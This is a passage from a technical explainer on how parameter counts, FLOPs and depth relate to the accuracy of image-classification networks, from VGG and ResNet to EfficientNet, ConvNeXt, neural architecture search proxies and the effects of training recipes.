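Simonyan and Zisserman tested the idea on a 13-layer network by replacing each pair of 3 × 3 layers with one 5 × 5 layer. By the formulas above, the shallower network has about 15% more convolutional weights, yet its top-1 error was 7% higher. But depth alone did not explain their results. They also trained two 16-layer networks that differ in three layers, which use 1 × 1 kernels in one network and 3 × 3 kernels in the other. The network with 1 × 1 kernels did worse, presumably because a 1 × 1 layer adds a nonlinearity but takes in no neighbouring pixels.

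Most of a VGG network's parameters are in its fully connected layers, so going from 11 to 19 layers increases the parameter count only slightly. PyTorch lists 132.9 million for VGG-11 and 143.7 million for VGG-19. Multiply-adds rise from 7.61 to 19.63 billion, and accuracy rises from 69.0% to 72.4%.

Global average pooling removed most of those fully connected weights, because a classifier that receives one average per channel needs only one weight per channel for each category. GoogLeNet took the idea from an earlier design called Network in Network, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). GoogLeNet's last grid is 7 × 7 × 1024. A fully connected layer with 4096 units on top of it, like VGG-16's, would have 206 million weights, while GoogLeNet's classifier has about one million.

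Averaging also discards each feature's position in the grid, which VGG-16's first fully connected layer can still use. The final layers can therefore compute a smaller set of functions. Even so, Szegedy and colleagues found that moving from fully connected layers to average pooling improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6%.

### Parallel branches and 1 × 1 reductions

The first Inception module in GoogLeNet receives 192 channels on a 28 × 28 grid. Its four branches apply 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions and a max-pooling step to the same input, and the module joins their outputs into 256 channels. Later layers can therefore use features from patterns of several sizes.

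A 5 × 5 convolution applied directly to the module's 192 input channels would need 153,600 weights and 120 million multiply-adds to produce 32 output channels. GoogLeNet's 5 × 5 branch first uses a 1 × 1 convolution to reduce the 192 channels to 16, so the branch needs only 15,872 weights and 12.4 million multiply-adds, about a tenth as many of each. The reduction also limits what the branch can compute, because its 5 × 5 kernels receive only 16 combinations of the 192 channels. With a similar reduction before the 3 × 3 kernels, the whole module needs 128 million multiply-adds.

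Iandola, Han and colleagues (2016) designed SqueezeNet to match AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer parameters. Its Fire module reduces the number of channels with 1 × 1 kernels, then applies both 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 kernels. The first Fire module turns 96 channels into 128 with 11,920 parameters, where a single 3 × 3 layer would need 110,720. SqueezeNet has no fully connected layers. It also pools late, because Iandola and colleagues expected larger feature maps to give higher accuracy. Late pooling adds no parameters, but it means the layers are applied at more positions.

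In PyTorch's list, SqueezeNet 1.0 has one forty-ninth of AlexNet's parameters, uses 15% more multiply-adds and is 1.6 points more accurate. Iandola and colleagues measured a smaller difference in accuracy, 57.5% for SqueezeNet against 57.2% for AlexNet. SqueezeNet still reached 57.5% after they removed about two thirds of its weights and stored the rest in 8 bits each.

SqueezeNet 1.1 has nearly as many parameters as version 1.0 but needs less than half the computation. *Efficient Deep Learning Architectures for Fast Identification of Bacterial Strains* (2021), which used both versions, reports 2.4 times less computation and 12,000 fewer parameters. Almost all the difference in parameters comes from the first layer, which has 64 kernels of 3 × 3 pixels in version 1.1 instead of 96 of 7 × 7. Much of the saving in computation comes from earlier pooling, which makes four of the eight Fire modules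 work on grids with about a quarter as many positions. Accuracy stays at about 58%. The two versions also have the same depth, so neither depth nor parameter count reflects the difference in computation.

### Bottlenecks, dense connections and grouped kernels

Kaiming He and colleagues used 1 × 1 convolutions to keep the computation in their deeper residual networks manageable. An early block in ResNet-34 has two 3 × 3 layers with 64 channels each, for a total of 73,728 weights. The corresponding block in ResNet-50 takes a 256-channel input. A 1 × 1 layer reduces it to 64 channels, a 3 × 3 layer processes those, and another 1 × 1 layer restores 256. This "bottleneck" block has 69,632 weights, slightly fewer than the ResNet-34 block, although it is one layer deeper and its input and output have four times as many channels. Two 3 × 3 layers with 256 channels each would have 1.18 million weights.

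The identity shortcut helps keep the block's weight count low. Replacing it with a 1 × 1 convolution from 256 channels to 256 would add 65,536 weights, nearly doubling the total.

Replacing ResNet-34's blocks with bottlenecks cut top-1 error from 24.52% to 22.85%, with predictions averaged over ten crops of each image, and raised the arithmetic only from 3.6 to 3.8 billion multiply-adds by He and colleagues' count. The same block made ResNet-152 possible. It is more than nine times as deep as VGG-16 and 6.7 points more accurate, with less than half the parameters and three quarters of the arithmetic. Shortcuts were also essential, because plain networks became harder to train as He and colleagues added layers.

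Each layer in a DenseNet block appends its output channels to its input channels and passes them all on, whereas a residual block adds its output to its input. Each layer in DenseNet-121 therefore needs to compute only 32 new channels. The sixth layer of the first block, for example, uses 65,536 weights to reduce its 224 input channels to 128 with 1 × 1 kernels and then compute 32 new ones with 3 × 3 kernels.

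This reuse reduces parameters more than multiply-adds. In Tan and Le's comparison, DenseNet-169 reaches 76.2% accuracy with 14 million parameters and 3.5 billion multiply-adds, while ResNet-50 reaches 76.0% with 26 million and 4.1 billion. DenseNet-121 has even fewer parameters, but in PyTorch's list it is 1.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50 despite being more than twice as deep.

ResNeXt-50 widens the 3 × 3 layers of ResNet-50 but keeps the parameters and FLOPs about the same by dividing each of these layers into 32 groups. Both networks are 50 layers deep. PyTorch lists 25.0 million parameters and 4.23 billion multiply-adds for ResNeXt-50, against 25.6 million and 4.09 billion for ResNet-50. With IMAGENET1K_V1 weights, ResNeXt-50 is 1.5 points more accurate.

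RegNetY combines grouped convolutions with squeeze-and-excitation units. Its variants are named for the number of multiply-adds they use, so 16GF stands for 16 billion. RegNetY-16GF is about a third as deep as ResNet-152 and 2.1 points more accurate, but it has more parameters and uses more multiply-adds.

### Depthwise separable layers in MobileNetV2

MobileNetV2 builds on the depthwise separable convolutions of the first MobileNet but inverts the bottleneck, so that shortcuts connect narrow layers and the layers between them are wide. One of its blocks takes 64 channels, expands them to 384 with 1 × 1 kernels, applies one 3 × 3 kernel to each channel, and uses a 1 × 1 layer to return to 64. Because the 3 × 3 kernels don't mix channels, the block has only 52,608 weights, while a standard 3 × 3 layer from 384 channels to 384 would have 1.33 million.

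In PyTorch's list, MobileNetV2 has an accuracy of 71.9% and VGG-16 has 71.6%, although VGG-16 has 40 times as many parameters and needs about 50 times as much arithmetic. Part of the difference is that MobileNetV2 uses batch normalisation and this VGG-16 does not. Adding it raises VGG-16 to 73.4%, which is still only 1.5 points above MobileNetV2, with 135 million more parameters.

### Compound scaling in EfficientNet

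A designer with more computing power available can make a network deeper, widen its layers or feed it larger images. Tan and Le studied how to divide the extra arithmetic among the three. Let $d$, $w$ and $r$ be the factors by which depth, width and resolution grow. A deeper network repeats its layers, so the cost grows with $d$. In the formula $k^2 C_{in} C_{out} H W$, a wider network multiplies both $C_{in}$ and $C_{out}$ by $w$, and a larger image multiplies both $H$ and $W$ by $r$. Therefore

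$$\text{FLOPs} \propto d \cdot w^2 \cdot r^2 .$$

In a network of standard convolutions, doubling the depth doubles the FLOPs, while doubling the width or the resolution quadruples them. A depthwise layer's FLOPs grow only linearly with the width $w$, but the 1 × 1 layers around it account for most of the FLOPs in these networks.

Compound scaling ties the three factors together with a single number $\phi$:

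$$d = 1.2^{\phi}, \quad w = 1.1^{\phi}, \quad r = 1.15^{\phi}.$$

Tan and Le found the constants 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15 with a small grid search on their base network, EfficientNet-B0, under the condition that one step should roughly double the arithmetic. One step multiplies it by

$$1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 = 1.2 \times 1.21 \times 1.3225 \approx 1.92 .$$

EfficientNet's scaling rule predicts 0.75 billion multiply-adds for B1, up from 0.39 billion for B0. Tan and Le list 0.70 billion for B1 and note that rounding moves the real figures away from the theoretical ones. Seven scaling steps would increase multiply-adds by a factor of 96, and PyTorch's count for B7 is 97 times its count for B0.

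Parameters grow much more slowly than multiply-adds, because raising the resolution adds none. One step multiplies them by about $1.2 \times 1.21 = 1.45$, and seven steps by about 14. The actual ratio between B7 and B0 is 12.5. A chart of the EfficientNet family's accuracy therefore looks very different when plotted against parameters than against multiply-adds.

Tan and Le tested the method by scaling MobileNetV1, MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. The table gives the results for EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, whose scaled versions need roughly four times as many multiply-adds as the originals. Each cell gives multiply-adds in billions and top-1 accuracy.

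| Change | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4; 77.3% | 4.1; 76.0% |
| Depth × 4 | 1.8; 79.0% | 16.2; 78.1% |
| Width × 2 | 1.8; 78.9% | 14.7; 77.7% |
| Resolution × 2 | 1.9; 79.1% | 16.4; 77.5% |
| Compound scaling | 1.8; 81.1% | 16.7; 78.8% |

Scaling EfficientNet-B0's depth, width and resolution together (compound scaling) improved accuracy by at least 2 points more than scaling any one of them alone, with almost the same FLOPs. The version with doubled resolution kept the original 5.3 million parameters, yet matched the accuracy of the deeper and wider versions, which have at least three times as many. On ResNet-50, compound scaling was only 0.7 points better than the best single change, so the benefit depends on the starting network.

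B0 came from an automated search that scored each candidate by its accuracy multiplied by $(\text{FLOPs}/T)^{-0.07}$, with a target $T$ of 400 million. A candidate with twice the FLOPs had to be about 5% more accurate in relative terms, say 80.8% instead of 77%, to get the same score, so the family's low FLOPs are partly a result of searching for them. Tan and Le credit the family's accuracy to its architecture, scaling and training settings together.

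### Large depthwise kernels in ConvNeXt

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, separated the effects of design and training more carefully. They wanted to know why vision transformers, which mix information between image positions with attention instead of fixed kernels, had overtaken convolutional networks. They first retrained ResNet-50 with a training recipe for transformers, which raised its accuracy to 78.8%, then kept that recipe fixed while they changed the architecture step by step.

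Changing the number of blocks in the network's four stages from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 3, 3, 9 and 3 raised accuracy to 79.4%. Replacing the first layers with a single 4 × 4 convolution of stride 4 added 0.1 points. Depthwise convolutions lowered both multiply-adds and accuracy, so Liu and colleagues widened the first stage from 64 channels to 96, which gave 80.5% at 5.3 billion multiply-adds. An inverted bottleneck like MobileNetV2's then reduced multiply-adds to 4.6 billion, with accuracy at 80.6%.

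The next change moved the depthwise layer to the start of the block, where there are fewer channels. This reduced FLOPs to 4.1 billion and accuracy to 79.9%. Enlarging the kernels from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 brought accuracy back to 80.6% with roughly the same number of FLOPs.

Large kernels add few weights here because each one covers a single channel. In a block with 96 channels, going from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 kernels increases the depthwise layer from 864 weights to 4,704, but the two 1 × 1 layers have 73,728 in total, so the whole block grows by about 5%. In a standard convolution, the same change would multiply the weights by 5.4.

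Liu and colleagues achieved one of their largest gains without changing parameters, depth or FLOPs. They removed all but one of the activation functions in each block, and accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.3%. Changes to the normalisation layers added another 0.2 points, and separate layers for shrinking the grid brought the final network, ConvNeXt-T, to 82.0% at 4.5 billion multiply-adds. The redesign gained 3.2 points over the retrained ResNet-50 with about 10% more multiply-adds.

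Liu and colleagues saw no further gain from kernels above 7 × 7, but *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reported improvements from using kernels of up to 31 × 31 in ConvNeXt, especially on tasks other than classification. On those tasks, ConvNeXt-T with the larger kernels outperformed the original ConvNeXt-S, which has 50 million parameters to ConvNeXt-T's 29 million.

ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B7 both reach 84.1% accuracy in PyTorch's list, but ConvNeXt-B has 34% more parameters (88.6 million against 66.3 million) and uses 59% fewer multiply-adds (15.36 billion against 37.75 billion). It uses fewer multiply-adds mainly because it takes 224-pixel images, while EfficientNet-B7 takes 600-pixel images, which have seven times as many pixels. When Liu and colleagues gave ConvNeXt-B 384-pixel images, its multiply-adds rose to 45 billion and its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%, with no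 new parameters.

### Convolutional families of 2025 and 2026

Recent designs have continued to raise accuracy at sizes close to ConvNeXt-T's. *OverLoCK* (Lou and Yu, 2025) reports 84.2% accuracy for OverLoCK-T, which beats ConvNeXt-B with about a third of the parameters and FLOPs. One part of the network quickly computes a coarse summary of the image, which another part uses to guide a closer analysis.

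That second part computes a new kernel at each position instead of storing fixed ones. It compares the position with 49 regions of the summary and multiplies the 49 results by a learned matrix, which has 49 × 169 = 8281 weights for a 13 × 13 kernel. A standard convolution applies the same kernels at every position of every image, so OverLoCK's layers can compute functions that a standard layer cannot. Computing the kernels adds many operations but relatively few parameters.

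In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) instead cover large patches by combining depthwise kernels of 7 × 7, 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 pixels. They report a family of model sizes, some of which follow.

| Network | Image width (pixels) | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniConvNet-A | 224 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 77.0 |
| UniConvNet-N0 | 224 | 10.2 | 1.65 | 81.6 |
| UniConvNet-T | 224 | 30.3 | 5.1 | 84.2 |
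| UniConvNet-B | 224 | 97.6 | 15.9 | 85.0 |
| UniConvNet-T | 384 | 30.3 | 15.0 | 85.4 |
| UniConvNet-B | 384 | 97.6 | 46.6 | 85.9 |

At a fixed image size, this family's models are always more accurate when they have more parameters and use more arithmetic. Across image sizes, parameter count does not reliably predict accuracy, even in this family. UniConvNet-T on 384-pixel images has less than a third of the parameters of UniConvNet-B on 224-pixel images and needs slightly less arithmetic, but is 0.4 points more accurate.

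In comparing UniConvNet with other networks, Wang and Xi list ConvNeXt-T at 5.0 billion multiply-adds and ConvNeXt-S at 9.0 billion, but Liu and colleagues report 4.5 and 8.7 billion. Wang and Xi seem to have rounded the figures for these older networks to whole billions, but not those for UniConvNet. By Liu and colleagues' count, UniConvNet-T needs 13% more multiply-adds than ConvNeXt-T, not 2% more. It is 2.1 points more accurate either way.

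FlyVision, a network based on the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, has few parameters but needs a lot of arithmetic. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* presented it in October 2026. Besides ordinary layers, it has recurrent stages and stages that pass information along a graph, and these raise its operation count. The larger version has 3.7 million parameters, about a third of ResNet-18's 11.7 million, but needs 14.8 billion FLOPs against ResNet-18's 3.6 billion. The paper counts two FLOPs per multiply-add, so these figures correspond to 7.4 and 1.8 billion multiply-adds. FlyVision reached 66.25% accuracy, and a ResNet-18 trained with the same software reached 69.25%. MobileNetV2, with slightly fewer parameters than FlyVision and about one twenty-fifth of its arithmetic, reaches 71.9% in PyTorch's list.

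## How well the counts predict accuracy

Within a single family of networks, the counts predict accuracy very well. PyTorch publishes weights for members of VGG, ResNet, DenseNet, MNASNet, ShuffleNetV2, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, EfficientNetV2, RegNetX, RegNetY and ConvNeXt. In all eleven families, ranking the members by parameters or by multiply-adds also ranks them by accuracy, at least for the first set of weights PyTorch released for each network. RegNetY, for example, follows this pattern across an eightyfold range of multiply-adds.

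| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1, first weights (%) | Top-1, second weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY-400MF | 4.3 | 0.40 | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| RegNetY-800MF | 6.4 | 0.83 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| RegNetY-1.6GF | 11.2 | 1.61 | 78.0 | 80.9 |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 19.4 | 3.18 | 78.9 | 82.0 |
| RegNetY-8GF | 39.4 | 8.47 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 83.6 | 15.91 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
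| RegNetY-32GF | 145.0 | 32.28 | 80.9 | 83.4 |

The second weights come from a newer training recipe but give the same order. But the gains shrink quickly as the networks grow. With the first weights, doubling the FLOPs adds 2.4 points at the small end of the family and 0.5 at the large end.

Depth predicts accuracy slightly less reliably than parameters or multiply-adds do. DenseNet-161 has 40 fewer layers than DenseNet-201 but is 0.2 points more accurate. It is also wider, with more parameters and more multiply-adds.

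### Parameter count against purpose-built predictors

Quick predictors of accuracy matter most in neural architecture search, where a program looks for the best design among thousands or millions of candidates. Training every candidate would take too much computation, so researchers have invented "zero-cost proxies", scores computed from an untrained network, usually with one small batch of images. One such score, nwot, measures how differently a network's ReLUs respond to different images.

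To test these scores, several groups have trained large sets of networks and published all the accuracies. The 15,625 networks in NAS-Bench-201 share an overall plan but differ in a small cell, which each network repeats many times. Each of the cell's six connections has five options ($5^6 = 15{,}625$), including a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling and a plain shortcut.

The usual measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ networks by the score and again by trained accuracy, and let $d_i$ be the difference between network $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties,

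$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For PyTorch's five ResNets, the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy is 1.

*NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 scores, including parameters and FLOPs as baselines, on 28 combinations of search space and task. FLOPs and nwot had the highest rank correlations with accuracy across the benchmarks. Some more elaborate scores did well on NAS-Bench-201 but did worse on average than parameters and FLOPs on the other benchmarks.

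The review *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) found the same for 200 ordinary ImageNet convolutional networks from timm, a widely used library of image models. It excluded any trained with extra data or distillation. Parameters and FLOPs correlated with accuracy more strongly than any zero-cost proxy did, and the correlation was above 0.9 within ResNets and their wider variants.

The review also used the counts to search among networks built from MobileNetV2's blocks with at most 600 million FLOPs. Choosing the candidate with the most FLOPs took 1.5 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) and found a network with 73.1% accuracy on ImageNet. Choosing by parameters took two minutes and gave 72.9%. A one-shot search, which trains a single large network containing all the candidates, reached 74.4% but took 200 GPU-hours. The search by FLOPs used less than 1% of that time, and its network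 was 1.3 points less accurate.

According to the review, this crude score works because parameter count correlates with several useful properties at once, while most zero-cost proxies measure only one. Larger networks can fit more complicated functions and tend to score higher on new images when trained properly. Among networks of similar depth, wider ones are also easier to train. The training explanation depends on the benchmarks containing networks of similar depth, so it gives no reason to expect parameter count to work as well across designs that differ in depth.

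### Where the rank correlations fall

*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the counts with recent predictors on four search spaces. The first three vary the networks' wiring or operations, and the last varies only the width of their stages. ZiCo is a single score based on gradients, and AZ-NAS combines four scores. CoRA-Refine, the paper's own method, combines several scores and then corrects them by briefly training a sample of the candidates, which takes about 1% of the compute needed to train them all. The table gives Spearman correlations with trained accuracy.

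| Search space | Parameters | FLOPs | ZiCo | AZ-NAS | CoRA-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| TransNAS-Bench-101 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| NATS-Bench, widths only | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues write that no single score robustly beats the counts on both kinds of space. In their table, however, ZiCo beats parameter count on all four spaces, though by less than 0.02 on the last. The counts remain a reasonable baseline, but combined scores now beat them by a wide margin wherever the wiring varies. On the width-only space, the combined score AZ-NAS still does worse than parameter count.

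Parameters and FLOPs have the same correlation with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201 because they rank its networks almost identically. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two counts there. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) attributes this to the fixed structure of the cell. Every network repeats its cell at the same grid sizes and widths, so a 3 × 3 convolution has nine times the weights and multiply-adds of a 1 × 1 convolution wherever it appears.

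Neither parameters nor FLOPs is the better predictor of accuracy in general. The two counts can rank networks differently when the networks put their weights in different stages, because widening a late stage adds more weights than widening an early one but applies them on a smaller grid. When only the widths vary, parameters predict accuracy much better than FLOPs do, 0.82 against 0.51. FLOPs are the better predictor on another benchmark, NAS-Bench-Macro, where *Prioritized Architecture Sampling with Monto-Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.66 for FLOPs and 0.32 for parameters.

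Kendall's τ, a related statistic, is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the chance that the larger of two random networks is also the more accurate is therefore $(1+\tau)/2$. Yang and colleagues' τ for parameters on NAS-Bench-201 and CIFAR-10 is 0.58, so the larger network is more accurate 79% of the time. The supplement to *AZ-NAS* (2024) gives τ for parameters as 0.41 in ENAS, 0.29 in NASNet and 0.24 in Amoeba, which are older search spaces. In Amoeba, the larger network is more accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

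The same supplement shows how badly choosing by size can go. In each of five trials, the network with the most parameters was chosen from 1000 random candidates in the Amoeba space. The five chosen networks had an average accuracy of 76.8% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 37.3 points. Four networks at about 93.5% and one at 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, would produce almost exactly those numbers, so one of the five probably failed to train at all.

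The counts also predict accuracy much less well among the best networks, the ones a search is meant to find. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* recomputed the correlations for the top 5% of networks by accuracy, and the correlations for parameters and FLOPs fell sharply on both NAS-Bench-201 and the width-only space. Those for most other proxies also fell. Much of the correlation over a whole space therefore comes from separating poor networks from decent ones.

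On NAS-Bench-201, choosing the network with the most parameters or the most FLOPs gives 71.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while the best network in the search space reaches 73.5%. The gap is wider on a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-pixel images, at 41.4% against 47.3%. One reason is that maximising parameters never selects a shortcut, even where one would improve accuracy. A shortcut has no parameters and a 3 × 3 convolution has the most, so the largest cell has a 3 × 3 convolution on all six connections.

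Changing the images can remove the correlation between parameter count and accuracy. *A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports this correlation for 1000 networks from the NAS-Bench-201 search space on three datasets. It was 0.73 on CIFAR-100, −0.002 on spherical CIFAR-100 (the same images projected onto a hemisphere and randomly rotated), and −0.04 on random noise labelled by random networks.

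The correlation between parameter count and accuracy also depends on the task. For 100 networks from TransNAS-Bench-101, it was 0.72 for recognising scenes and 0.05 for reconstructing images. A network has the same number of parameters for every task, so parameter count always ranks the networks in the same order. If the best design for one task is a poor design for another, that ranking must be wrong for at least one of them.

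### Many networks on the same budget

A direct way to test a count is to hold it fixed and see how much accuracy still varies. *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), which introduced RegNet, did this for FLOPs. It defined a broad space of networks with 16 adjustable settings, such as the depth and width of each stage, then sampled hundreds of networks with about 400 million multiply-adds each and trained them briefly. It compared spaces by the share of sampled networks below each level of error, because a single best network might have done well by chance.

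Each round of sampling suggested a restriction, such as making the widths follow a simple rule. The final RegNet space has six settings and is nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller than the broad space. Its networks had lower errors than those of the broad space at the same FLOPs. This also held at higher FLOPs, with longer training, with five stages instead of four and with different kinds of block. In the paper's experiments, the best networks had nearly the same depth at every FLOP level and became wider as the budget grew, so depth was a poor guide to which of them was more accurate.

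An earlier paper, *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019), measured how much error varied among networks trained on CIFAR-10. More than 80% of the residual networks it sampled had an error below 8%, but only about 15% of the plain networks did. To check whether size caused the gap, it simulated random searches that controlled for parameter count. The searches still found better models faster among the residual networks.

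Published ImageNet models have a similar spread. PyTorch lists five convolutional networks that need between 4.0 and 4.5 billion multiply-adds.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Top-1, first weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.09 | 76.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 20.0 | 4.29 | 76.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 25.0 | 4.23 | 77.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 4.46 | 82.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.3 | 4.39 | 83.4 |

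Accuracy varies by more than seven percentage points, and the most accurate network, EfficientNet-B4, has the fewest parameters. Its accuracy comes partly from using images 380 pixels wide.

In a rough comparison across families, using the fifteen networks compared earlier, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-B, accuracy has a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with parameters and 0.68 with multiply-adds. Its correlation with the year of publication is 0.71, so for these networks the date predicts accuracy better than either count. Depth has the highest correlation, at 0.86, but it is hard to separate from date because the networks from before 2015 have at most 22 layers and those from after 2016 have at least 50. Among the nine networks with at least 50 layers, the correlation with depth falls to 0.51. Fifteen hand-picked networks are a small sample, and a different choice would change all of these values.

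### Parameters and FLOPs as substitutes for each other

Some tables give only parameters or only FLOPs, and readers infer one from the other. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) reports that the correlation between the two counts in published models was 0.772 for convolutional networks and 0.994 for transformers. For convolutional networks, a straight-line fit on one count therefore leaves about 40% of the variation in the other unexplained.

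The formulas for the two kinds of layer account for most of this difference. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and applies nearly all its weights to every patch, at every depth, so its multiply-adds are close to its parameters times the number of patches. PyTorch's ViT-B/32 cuts a 224-pixel image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and adds one position for the class, for a total of 50. Multiplying its 88.2 million parameters by 50 gives 4.41 billion, which matches the listed count. In a convolutional network the grid shrinks from stage to stage, so the number of times a weight is used depends on its stage.

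The close match for transformers also depends on the patch size. ViT-B/16 has nearly the same number of parameters as ViT-B/32, but its patches are 16 pixels wide instead of 32, so it processes four times as many and needs 17.56 billion multiply-adds.

Desislavov and colleagues attribute the correlation between parameters and FLOPs in convolutional networks to designers' habits. Designers usually increase depth, width and image size together, which raises both counts, although the architecture doesn't require it.

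Networks with roughly the same FLOPs as AlexNet can be much more accurate. AlexNet, from 2012, needs 1.42 billion FLOPs, counting each multiply-add as two operations, and has an accuracy of 56.5%. The first MobileNet, from 2017, reached 70.6% with 1.14 billion, and EfficientNet-B1, from 2019, reached 79.1% with 1.40 billion. That is a gain of 22.6 points in seven years with no increase in arithmetic. Training EfficientNet-B1 with additional images raised its accuracy to 81.5% at the same FLOPs. The architecture did not change, so those 2.4 points came entirely from training.

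### One ResNet-50, many recipes

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) studied how accurate they could make ResNet-50 by changing only its training. They used PyTorch's version of the network and tested it at the usual resolution of 224 pixels.

| Training recipe | Passes over the training set | Width of training images (pixels) | Top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 224 | 75.3 |
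| PyTorch's first weights | 90 | 224 | 76.1 |
| A3 | 100 | 160 | 78.1 |
| A2 | 300 | 224 | 79.8 |
| A1 | 600 | 224 | 80.4 |

The 2015 network differs from PyTorch's version in the position of a few strides, but the 4.3-point improvement from 76.1% to 80.4% is on exactly the same architecture. In PyTorch's list, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 with the first weights gains only 2.2 points and nearly triples the arithmetic.

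The new recipes use a different optimiser, LAMB, and batches of 2048 images instead of 256. The learning rate falls smoothly instead of in steps. Mixup blends two training images into one, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. The original loss function makes the probabilities of the 1000 categories add up to one. Wightman and colleagues instead treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a blended image of a dog and a car can count fully as both. The longer recipes also skip some residual blocks at random during training.

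Longer training explains only part of the gain. Recipe A3 makes ten more passes over the training data than the original recipe and uses smaller images, yet its accuracy is 2.8 points higher.

Wightman and colleagues trained the same network with recipe A2 and 100 different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Random variation is therefore far too small to explain a gain of four or five points, but it is large enough to matter when two networks are only a few tenths of a point apart.

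They also applied A1 to other networks without adjusting it. The next table compares the resulting accuracies, in percent, with those the networks had before. ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds (billions) | Earlier top-1 | Top-1 with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 4.1 | 76.1 | 80.4 |
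| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 11.6 | 78.3 | 82.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.0 | 4.2 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| ViT-S | 22.0 | 4.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| ViT-B | 86.6 | 17.6 | 81.8 | 80.4 |

With the earlier recipes, EfficientNet-B0 was a point more accurate than ResNet-50, despite having a fifth of the parameters, but with A1 it is 3.4 points less accurate. EfficientNet-B2 was 4 points ahead of ResNet-50 and is level with it with A1. Even the order within a family can depend on the recipe. ViT-B has almost four times the parameters of ViT-S and used to be 2 points more accurate, but with A1 it is slightly less accurate. Wightman and colleagues think that larger and deeper networks need more regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training images. Results for ResNet-152 support this,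 as its accuracy rose from 81.8% with recipe A2 to 82.4% with stronger regularisation.

### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

Wightman and colleagues tested whether training architectures with the same recipe is enough to compare them fairly. They chose ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and tuned a recipe for each. The best they found was A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S. They then trained both networks with both recipes, each of which uses 300 passes over the training data and the same batch size.

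| Network | Top-1 with A2 (%) | Top-1 with T2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

The convolutional network is 0.3 points more accurate with the A2 recipe, but the transformer is 1.2 points more accurate with T2. Either experiment alone would look like a fair comparison, since both networks use the same recipe and images and have nearly the same number of parameters.

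ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, each trained with the A2 and T2 recipes, were also tested on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected images. DeiT-S scored higher with both recipes, by 68.1% to 67.9% with A2 and by 69.2% to 67.9% with T2. The 0.2-point margin with A2 is about the size of the variation between seeds on that test, so it is weak evidence. ResNet-50 scored the same with both recipes on the new images, although A2 was 0.7 points better on the usual validation set.

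Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as $f(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{N})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the architecture, $\mathcal{T}$ is the training recipe and $\mathcal{N}$ is measurement noise. Parameters, depth and FLOPs depend only on $\mathcal{A}$, so no formula based on them can give both 76.1% and 80.4% for ResNet-50. Any such formula must be wrong by at least 2.15 points for one of the two. Adding a correction for each recipe would not fix this, because the DeiT-S experiment shows that a recipe's effect depends on the architecture.

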